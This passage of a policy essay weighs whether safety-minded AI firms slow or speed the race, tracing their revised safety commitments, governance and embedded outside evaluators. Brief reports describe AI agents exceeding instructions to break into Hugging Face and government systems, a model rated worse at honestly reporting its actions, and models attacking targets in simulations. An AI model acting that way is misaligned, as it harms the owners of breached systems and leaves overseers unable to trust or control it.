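A careful newcomer can help in this model, but mainly by being slow. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that if one firm convincingly commits to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too. A government project that puts safety first could have the same effect. Anthropic's strategy is instead to be near the front and influence the others from there, and a company that needs to lead will struggle to convince others that it will go slowly.

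*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that companies would race however large the potential catastrophe. A company would suffer equally whether it won or lost the race, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect its choice between racing and waiting.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful result in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two companies continually choose how fast to go while safety research advances at a steady rate. The risk depends on how far the leading system is ahead of that research, so a leader can lower it by pausing. The companies race when the risk is low and pace themselves out of self-interest when it is high. At levels in between, either outcome can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

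But the risk must be quite high before slowing down pays. Suppose that developing at full speed raises both companies' profits by 10% a year, and that safety research advances half as fast as the companies can develop. Keeping to the pace of safety research then lowers their profit growth by five percentage points, so it pays only if racing carries a risk of disaster equivalent to more than 5% every year. These numbers are invented, but the required risk is high for a general reason, which is that Fudenberg and Koh assume a disaster costs a company only its future profits. Executives who also care about the other people it would kill should slow down at a much lower risk.

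The two papers differ on whether a company's own restraint reduces the danger. A company gains little safety by waiting if a rival would cause the catastrophe anyway, but a lot if the leader's system is the main source of danger. AI could plausibly move from the first situation to the second as a leader pulls ahead.

### What people did in a race

People don't always play the mathematically recommended strategy. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online, paired them as competing technology companies, and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

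In each round, each player could develop safely and move forward one step, or develop unsafely and move one and a half. If both were safe, each earned 1 unit of money, and if both were unsafe, each earned 2. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

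Winners, including those who tied, could then lose all their earnings in a setback. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had been unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers faced no setback.

These rules give a safe player a strong incentive to be unsafe. In a nine-round race with a 60% maximum, two players who are always safe earn 59 units each. If one of them is unsafe once, she wins outright and can expect about 103 units. If one player is always unsafe, the other can expect 27 units from always being unsafe too and 5.4 from staying safe.

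Players chose the unsafe option 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted a difference between the two higher levels but found none. People's general taste for gambling, measured beforehand, also didn't predict unsafe choices, though they had expected it to.

Events during the race were better predictors of unsafe choices. If a player's rival had just been unsafe, the odds that the player would be unsafe next roughly doubled. Falling behind, which gave the paper its title, had a weaker effect. Players who were ahead were less likely to take risks after a round in which both had been safe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses.

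The researchers looked for these patterns after their predictions had failed, so the patterns need a fresh test. In another analysis that allowed for some pairs being more reckless overall, the effect of the rival's last move shrank and narrowly missed statistical significance. The players also risked only a couple of pounds of their own, while an AI catastrophe would harm everyone. The experiment still gives some support to the idea that carelessness spreads between competitors. If so, care might spread too, as a careful company hopes.

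In a follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), language models played the same game and tended toward more extreme strategies than people. That could matter if companies use such models for advice on how fast to go.

### Did the careful companies speed things up?

OpenAI, which was founded partly out of fear of Google, is the clearest case of a new developer hurrying a rival. Google was still keeping its chatbot from the public when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it announced one called Bard about ten weeks later. Google might have released one eventually anyway.

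Anthropic's record is more mixed. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that releasing Claude later had real commercial consequences, though it also set the company's culture. By 2026, however, others were chasing Anthropic. In March, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, called Anthropic's success a "wake-up call" and told staff that OpenAI was "very much acting as if it's a code red", according to The Decoder. Tech Brew's *OpenAI’s new main quest is an old one* (2026) reports that OpenAI would therefore drop its "side quests" and concentrate on coding and business customers.

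Moving staff from one product to another isn't necessarily dangerous, but competition to build the best coding model probably speeds up the whole field more than competition over video would, because coding is a large part of AI research. Anthropic did much to start that competition, which adds to the self-acceleration that Amodei now wants to slow.

Anthropic has also sped up. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports one group's finding that the company was developing its AI twice as fast as it had the year before. This is weaker evidence about Anthropic's effect on other developers, because better AI tools were speeding up every company that had them.

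Shaya Zarkesh, who led Anthropic's internal research infrastructure team, left in 2026 partly over this question. In an open letter to former colleagues on 1 December, he wrote that he "no longer felt confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed". As *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes his argument, Anthropic thinks it must lead because only it will take the right precautions, and this belief has accelerated the race and made it harder for companies to cooperate. Zarkesh knows the company from the inside, but neither he nor Amodei can observe a world without Anthropic.

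Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes the related objection that by racing toward superintelligence in order to lead a race to the top, Anthropic draws its rivals into both races. That is a bad trade if even the best safety practices are inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes. In the worked example, *e* can't be large if the practices that rivals copy remove little risk.

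There is less evidence about the two newer companies, xAI and Safe Superintelligence. xAI added another well-funded competitor with products to sell. Safe Superintelligence plans to release nothing until it has a superintelligence, so for now it can pressure the others to move faster mainly by competing for researchers and money.

### What did rivals copy?

The best-documented case of copying is Anthropic's responsible scaling policy of 2023. OpenAI published a similar framework within months and Google followed the next spring, but Meta took 17 months, as *Don't rely on a race to the top* points out. In May 2024, governments meeting in Seoul had persuaded Meta and other companies to promise to publish such frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025, and Meta published its framework that month. Anthropic may well have supplied the idea, but governments had to persuade Meta, the slowest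 large American developer, to adopt it.

*Don't rely on a race to the top* calls this the adoption problem. Pressure to be safer doesn't ensure that nobody acts unsafely, and one careless developer may be enough for a catastrophe. In the worked example, *e* is an average over all the company's likely rivals. If the company's example improves the two most careful rivals but doesn't change the most reckless one, the average may look good while the worst danger remains.

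Companies are also quicker to copy some kinds of safety than others. When a model falsely reports that it has finished a task, customers complain, and the first company to fix the problem puts pressure on the rest. Customers don't complain about a 2% chance of catastrophe when the catastrophe doesn't happen, so companies face less pressure to copy measures that reduce that risk.

In *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amodei's list of costly decisions includes holding back the Mythos model for four months and turning away firms under Chinese control. OpenAI's decision in September to limit the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers looks similar. But a company that fears its product will help criminals has its own reasons to restrict access, whether or not Anthropic did so first.

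CA23 (2026) argues in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that the company's strategy is deeply flawed, but accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. CA23 also doubts that Anthropic will have even a month's lead to use for safety work when it matters most. If that is right, the case for the company rests heavily on the example it sets for competitors, because a lead of a few weeks would give it little time to do anything that a rival wouldn't.

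Nobody has measured *a* or *e* for any company. Haste is easier to see than the effect of a good example, because it shows in release dates and in what executives tell their staff. The example would outweigh the haste only if the copied policies changed what rivals do when caution would hurt their business, and publishing a framework is weak evidence of that. There is better reason to think that OpenAI and Anthropic sped up the field than that either has made it safer overall. That judgement could change if Anthropic's leading position helps bring about a real slowdown, since even a small chance of that might justify several points of added risk.

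### Learning from the leader's answers

Followers can copy some of a leader's progress without permission. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The developer doesn't need the leader's parameters, and it avoids much of the expensive work of finding out what good answers look like.

In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University built a passable assistant for less than $600 by taking a small model that Meta had released and training it on 52,000 examples generated by one of OpenAI's models. Matching a frontier model takes far more, including a strong starting model and a lot of computing power. Distillation therefore helps a follower catch up more than it helps it overtake the leader.

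Distillation also spreads ability more easily than care. A follower that trains on the leader's outputs may pick up some of the leader's habit of refusing dangerous requests, but it can delete the refusals from its training data. It gets none of the testing, security or monitoring around the leader's model. A careful company that improves the frontier therefore also improves its least careful followers' models, whether it wants to or not, and loses some of the lead it planned to use for safety work. If it is eight months ahead and distillation lets a rival close half the gap, its lead falls to four months.

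But this weakens one of the builders' favourite arguments, that the others would carry on just the same if a careful company stopped. Some of them would carry on more slowly, because they could no longer learn from its models. Holding back Mythos for four months also kept its answers from anyone who wanted to train on them. A company can get part of this benefit without stopping, for example by blocking suspicious accounts or hiding its model's step-by-step reasoning. Rivals can still train on the answers it sells to the public, though, and it needs those sales to stay at the front.

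### Talking a race into existence

A company can also cause haste by describing the situation as a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects American examples. President Trump wrote that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Mark Zuckerberg has stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Rendall and colleagues warn the United States against provoking a race that everybody could lose.

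AI companies have used the same language for smaller purposes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI argued that restricting training on copyrighted material would hurt America's chances against China. Such arguments can make a company's dislike of a copyright rule look like a concern for national strategy.

Rhetoric alone doesn't create a race. China's companies had commercial reasons to build strong AI before any American politician told them they were in a contest, and they would still have them if the speeches stopped. Rhetoric should matter most in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where racing and pacing can both last and each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In that range, a leader who keeps saying that the rival will never stop can help keep the rival racing.

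Companies can also come to expect restraint from each other, since each public statement in favor of slowing down gives the others a little more reason to think that they wouldn't be doing it alone. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, researchers from several companies signed a petition to pace AI development. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", as quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A colleague, Alex Zhao, warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. Altman said that the incident had made OpenAI pause its training, and that it might be necessary to pace development.

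A company's promise to go slowly gives its rivals little reassurance, because the company can make that promise while training a system no outsider has seen. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing was harder to sustain when companies could hide new abilities until release. The longer a company could hide them, the bigger the lead it could build before its rival found out and responded.

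## Have the companies kept their promises of restraint?

The large American AI developers have all published conditions under which they would hold back. Rivals can't see what a company is training, but they can read these promises, and some are now old enough to test the premise "we are more careful than they are".

A promise is good evidence about a company if it was specific, if keeping it required a sacrifice, and if the company kept or broke it in public. A promise to "take safety seriously" is too vague for anyone to say whether a company has broken it. Even a careless company will keep a promise that requires no sacrifice, so keeping one doesn't show that a company is careful. If a company decides in private whether to keep a promise, outsiders have to rely on its own account.

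Companies can also rewrite a promise before it comes due, which isn't strictly breaking it. Circumstances do change, but people wanted the promise because circumstances might become difficult. A company that rewrites it on those grounds gives people reason to rely less on its next promise.

### OpenAI's offer to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the final stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for safety. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

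OpenAI's charter includes a clause promising to step aside for a safer rival. Few promises would probably require an AI company to give up more. Keeping it would also show that OpenAI cared more about a safe result than about who achieved it. In its 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI cited the clause as a safeguard on its own incentives, alongside a cap on shareholders' returns. It removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025. The following April, it published new principles that no longer included the promise (Euronews, 2026). The charter was still on its website in June with the clause intact, so it's unclear whether OpenAI has withdrawn the promise or just stopped mentioning it.

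Nobody can prove that OpenAI broke the promise, because OpenAI decides which rivals are value-aligned and how close they are to AGI. Anthropic in early 2026 was the most plausible candidate for triggering the clause, and OpenAI responded to its success with the "code red". OpenAI could answer that Anthropic wasn't within two years of AGI, or wasn't especially safe, and the clause gives outsiders no way to check either claim.

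In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to "superalignment", research on controlling AI much cleverer than people, over the next four years. In May 2024 people familiar with the work told Fortune that the team had never received close to that much and that the company had repeatedly refused its requests. The team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. The sources were unnamed and the four years had not run out, but dissolving the team makes it doubtful that OpenAI would keep the promise.

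OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026). *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) found no mention of safety in the 2024 version. The change attracted a lot of attention, but it is weak evidence of a broken promise because the old wording didn't commit OpenAI to anything specific.

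Under the first version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's main safety policy, from December 2023, OpenAI would not release a model that it still rated above "medium" risk after adding safeguards. In April 2025, *Updating our Preparedness Framework* added that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

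Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause, and of a change that made testing for disinformation voluntary. OpenAI says the framework is still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks, and that some of its practices go beyond what the law requires. The duty to announce any adjustment is valuable because it would make a retreat visible, but OpenAI judges whether the other conditions hold.

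### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Eleven other companies have adopted policies like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organization GovAI. Anthropic sorted its required safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, each stricter than the last.

The original policy also dealt with what would happen if Anthropic couldn't build the safeguards in time. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes it as requiring the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". Anthropic has revised the policy repeatedly since then:

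- **October 2024.** Anthropic replaced tests fixed in advance with a general argument that a model was far from a dangerous threshold. It extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six. If a model might be able to copy itself and keep running without help, this would now prompt further evaluation but not automatically stricter safeguards.
- **March 2025.** Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes. It gave up a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models that reached the level below.
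- **May 2025.** Anthropic narrowed its level 3 security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a foreign state. Eight days later it put level 3 into effect for a new model.
- **February 2026.** Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the unconditional pledge to pause.
- **April to July 2026.** Four smaller revisions followed. One clarified that Anthropic might still pause voluntarily, and another gave an outside trust more influence over reviews.

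The May 2025 change looks bad because Anthropic relaxed a standard just before it had to meet it. Its explanation is reasonable, though. The danger at that level came mainly from many users having access to an unguarded model, and few employees were capable of stealing one. An outsider can't tell whether the danger or the deadline led Anthropic to this conclusion.

The February change was much bigger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which was still in force in early December, separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry standards that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

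When it announced the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) explained that the thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials finished. Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped. No company could meet some of the later standards alone, since the research organization RAND judged that defending a model against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

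Anthropic admitted that it was changing its pledge, which is better than if it had defined the higher safety levels so loosely that it would always meet them. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive's objection to making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues that if careful companies stop, the least careful ones set the pace, but that was equally true when it made the pledge in 2023.

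Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats Anthropic's rewrite of the policy as a matter of trust and asks how far the company broke its promises. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, thinks making such specific commitments was a mistake from the start and prefers aspirational goals. He wasn't at Anthropic when it made them. He may be right about what makes a good policy, but other people had reason to rely on the old one. Recruits who chose Anthropic because of such a policy can't get back the years they worked there if the company later withdraws it.

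The old policy did change Anthropic's behavior. To meet level 3, the company built increasingly accurate filters to block requests that might help with chemical and biological weapons. To its credit, it applied these safeguards in May 2025 even though it wasn't sure that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic says it could do this "at reasonable costs", so it kept the promise while doing so was practical and withdrew the harder part when it foresaw that keeping it might not be.

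### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic still commits to delaying development in two situations. The first is when it has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same case. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

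There is no commitment to pause in a close race with a careless competitor, which is exactly the situation the careful-builder argument describes. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but it doesn't promise to.

The bar for "highly capable" is also high. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI research by AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. In July, Anthropic clarified that the second test isn't met if progress is steady or slowing overall, even if AI has made it dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, reasoning that such a trend might continue without accelerating. This is a defensible definition of runaway self-improvement, but it means that AI could already be greatly speeding up its own development before either promise applies.

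Anthropic now relies more on disclosure. It publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, along with a list of safety goals that it grades publicly but doesn't treat as binding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records one success. The company aimed to build an internal method of getting past its biological weapons filters that worked as well as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. It reported meeting this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was specific, but Anthropic assessed the result itself, and the work didn't require it to delay a product.

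### When every company waits for the others

OpenAI's clause about rivals and Anthropic's new policy both contain conditional commitments, which require restraint only while rivals show the same restraint. There is a good case for them, since countries make arms control agreements on the same basis, and a company is more likely to keep a promise that doesn't require it to lose to its rivals. If all the companies would rather be careful together, conditional commitments let each one be careful without being exploited.

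One careless company can lead the others to become less careful. Suppose four companies each have an independent 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The total risk is about 2%. One company then weakens its safeguards, its own risk rises to 2%, and the total rises to about 3.5%. The other three have promised only to stay safer than this competitor, so each lets its own risk rise to 1.9%. The total is now about 7.5%.

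Each of the three adds less than one and a half percentage points of risk, and might honestly judge that this isn't a meaningful increase when a reckless developer already exists. Together, they more than double the risk. Like Glover's bandits, each can say that its own contribution makes little difference. The least careful company has effectively set the standard for everyone, without asking the others to follow it.

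A company may also relax its safeguards because it wrongly believes a rival has done so. Conditional promises depend on what each company believes about the others, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether its conditions hold. If one company acts on a false suspicion, the others then have a real reason to suspect it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* reports the same problem from September 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted to slow down but neither wanted to do so without some assurance about the other.

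### Google, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, provided for pausing a model's development or release if the model approached a dangerous threshold before the right safeguards were ready. It also allowed other measures, such as more precise tests. In February 2025, a year before Anthropic made a similar change, Google added that some safeguards were recommendations for the whole industry, and that its own use of them might depend on whether other developers used them.

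The same month, Google dropped its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. The promise was specific, and contracts were at stake. Hassabis and a colleague explained the new policy with the "better our democracy" argument, citing global competition and arguing that democracies should lead in AI.

Google has also been slow to keep an easier promise. At the 2024 Seoul summit, it promised to be open about how it tests its models, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report and published a short one about three weeks later. In August, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking its word. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments.

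Meta's framework of February 2025 requires the company to stop developing a model that reaches "critical" risk. But a model is critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and Meta can't reduce that risk. The framework has no separate clause about rivals, but if one has already released an equally dangerous model, Meta's might not be unique and so might not count as critical. Meta also promises to secure a critical model only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable".

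Musk's xAI promised in February 2025 to finish its framework within three months and took six. In the meantime it released a new flagship model, Grok 4, without a safety report. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that the company had tested it for dangerous abilities. The finished framework sets a precise limit on dishonesty: a model should lie less than half the time on a test of whether it contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Such precision is unusual and welcome because outsiders can check whether the company meets the limit, but meeting this one is poor evidence of care.

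### Who can overrule the chief executive?

Companies might keep difficult promises more reliably if someone inside had the power to force them to. OpenAI's nonprofit board once had that job. In June 2023, Altman told an interviewer that nobody should trust one person with this technology, and that "the board can fire me. I think that's important." The board fired him that November, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, but had to take him back within five days.

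The directors may have handled the dismissal badly, since they gave staff and investors almost no explanation. A law firm later reviewed the dismissal and concluded that Altman's conduct had not required it. So although the episode shows that the legal right to dismiss a chief executive may not be enough to stop a dangerous project, it doesn't prove that a board could never stop one.

OpenAI proposed ending its nonprofit's control in December 2024, then reversed that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October 2025 its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. The nonprofit received about 26% of the shares and appoints the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not investors' returns, and a committee of the nonprofit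 can stop a release. These are strong formal powers, but the board of 2023 had strong formal powers too, and the nonprofit and the company started out with almost the same directors.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's directors, has a mostly advisory role in safety decisions. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make "the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about it. The trust can demand an outside review, and the reviewers need its approval. The board must consult the trust before changing the policy but does not need its approval.

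The trust has more power when Anthropic wants to go ahead mainly because other companies' systems are dangerous anyway. Both the trust and the board must then approve the risk report. Anthropic must also compare its safeguards with its rivals', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. Anyone making the careful-builder argument inside Anthropic therefore has to write it down and persuade people with no financial stake. None of the other companies' policies has a safeguard quite like this, but it depends on executives admitting that the argument played a major part in their decision.

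DeepMind's founders tried hardest to arrange outside control and got the least. When Google bought the company, it promised them an ethics board, but it never published the board's membership. The founders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure because they thought no single corporation should control very powerful AI. Parmy Olson reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in 2021 that Google had ended the talks and that a group of mostly Google executives would review ethical questions. Co-founder Demis Hassabis stayed and now leads Google's AI research.

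### When they did hold back

OpenAI cancelled the October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", in the words of Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it stayed within its authority and honestly reported what it had done. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models a week before the cancellation, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without permission.

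Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI "a fair bit of credit" for this decision. It was public and visibly costly, since OpenAI announced it the day before its annual developer conference and some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. But OpenAI planned to build later models on the same foundation and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the delay cost it weeks of sales rather than the whole investment.

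Jackson also points out that GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, had problems. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that the model carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Its output often seemed to identify the situations as simulated, though it also attacked targets it had described as real. People may reasonably ask how GPT-6 met a standard strict enough to stop GPT-6.1, if the standard was that strict.

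Anthropic's best-known act of restraint is holding back Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, for four months. It first gave the model only to selected organizations so that they could repair their software. The Responsible Scaling Policy didn't require this, so the decision is better evidence of its leaders' judgement than of whether they will keep an inconvenient promise.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced another delay, of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. It was also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work, after already moving dozens. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no specific incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes it as a pause in the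 general release of new advanced models. A delay in training restrains a company more than a delay in release, because it can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the announcement. Investors evidently didn't see the delay as a great sacrifice, but it could still hurt the company, since share prices move for many reasons and customers may go elsewhere. Nolan also notes that Amodei wants a law requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one, while Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. The gap suggests that Anthropic will restrain itself much less if its rivals don't have to do the same.

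The same companies also failed to contain their own systems in 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and reached Australian government medical data. Jackson reports that the company seems not to have told officials about the medical data for weeks. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

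Anthropic had incidents too. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) reports that from July the company disclosed several cases in which its models had reached real outside systems during security tests. In October it cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. Both steps count in its favour, but a more careful company might have restricted access before the first incident.

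| Promise or decision | Could outsiders check it? | Cost to the company | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: assist a safer project that is close to AGI | Hardly, since OpenAI judges the rival | Enormous | Missing from its 2026 principles |
| OpenAI: 20% of its 2023 computing power for superalignment | Only through insiders | High | Reportedly not delivered, and the team dissolved |
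| Anthropic: stronger safeguards for more dangerous models | Partly | "Reasonable", by its own account | Kept in May 2025, after narrowing the security standard |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall behind | Partly | Possibly very high | Withdrawn in February 2026, before it was needed |
| Google: no AI for weapons or abusive surveillance | Partly | Lost contracts | Withdrawn in February 2025 |
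| Meta: stop developing "critical" models | Hardly, since Meta judges the risk | High | No public test so far |
| xAI: finish its framework in three months | Yes | Low | Three months late |
| OpenAI: cancel GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes | A delay of some weeks | Done without a specific prior promise |
| Anthropic: limit access to Mythos | Yes | Four months of wider sales | Done without a specific prior promise |

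Anthropic and OpenAI have both given up revenue for safety when their leaders chose to, but both have been worse at keeping expensive promises made years in advance. Anthropic has a somewhat better claim to be careful than OpenAI, because it kept its level 3 commitment and explained its retreat from the pledge to pause. It has a much better claim than xAI. But its claim now rests mainly on its leaders' discretion, and the careful-builder argument holds only if they use that discretion well when a careless rival is close.

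Two of Anthropic's newer commitments have dates. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company has also promised to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by that date. Outsiders will be able to see whether the framework appears on time, but they won't know whether Anthropic's safety progress justified resuming training unless the company lets them examine the evidence.

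## Inspectors, audits and laws

An outside overseer could examine that evidence and tell the public what it shows. Whether people should believe the overseer more than the company depends on who appoints and pays it, what it may see and publish, and whether it can stop a training run or a release. An overseer that the company picks, pays and can dismiss is little more independent than one of the company's own departments. Even an overseer that no company can dismiss is of little use if it sees only what companies choose to send.

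### Evaluators with desks at Anthropic

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier AI company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to embedded evaluators, outside examiners who work inside the company. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. They would also help assess how it trains its models, not just the finished products, because a test just before release may come too late. Amodei committed Anthropic to doing this without waiting for its rivals.

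His example of an evaluator was METR, the nonprofit that Benton left Anthropic to join. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment, desks, and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

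Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in certain categories, and it decides what falls into them. Dmytro Sizov's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот»* (Сизов, 2026) gives customer data, privileged legal advice and details of model architecture as examples. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information.

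The first big test of these terms came three weeks later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's time, for a company with thousands of employees. The evaluators held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. On Anthropic's main index of benchmark scores, they estimated that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration.

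Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. That is a reasonable concern, especially for a company that wants the field to slow down, but a company protecting its trade secrets would give the same reason, and the public can't tell which motive is behind the redactions. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but it wrote that people have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. A government official with the right to read the full version could at least tell the public whether the redactions were fair.

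Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic planned a check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe, but dropped it partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. OpenAI's promise of 20% for superalignment also concerned the division of computing power. Outsiders learned of OpenAI's reported failure to keep that promise only because insiders talked to a reporter.

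### Bank examiners and Enron's auditor

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. Karpf objects that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them and threatens heavy fines. He thinks Anthropic's arrangement is closer to Enron's with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books until the energy company's frauds caused its collapse in 2001.

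An American bank can't choose its federal examiners, refuse them entry or dismiss them. It pays for much of their work through compulsory fees, which it can't cut to punish an awkward examiner. Examiners may look at any record they want, and their agency can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it or remove its managers. They publish almost nothing because the law keeps their reports and ratings confidential. METR, by contrast, can tell the public what it thinks but can't make Anthropic do anything, including give it access again.

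Regulators may not use the legal powers they have. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors at the Federal Reserve had 31 unresolved findings against it. In its own review, the Federal Reserve concluded that the supervisors had seen many of the weaknesses but hadn't done enough to make the bank fix them.

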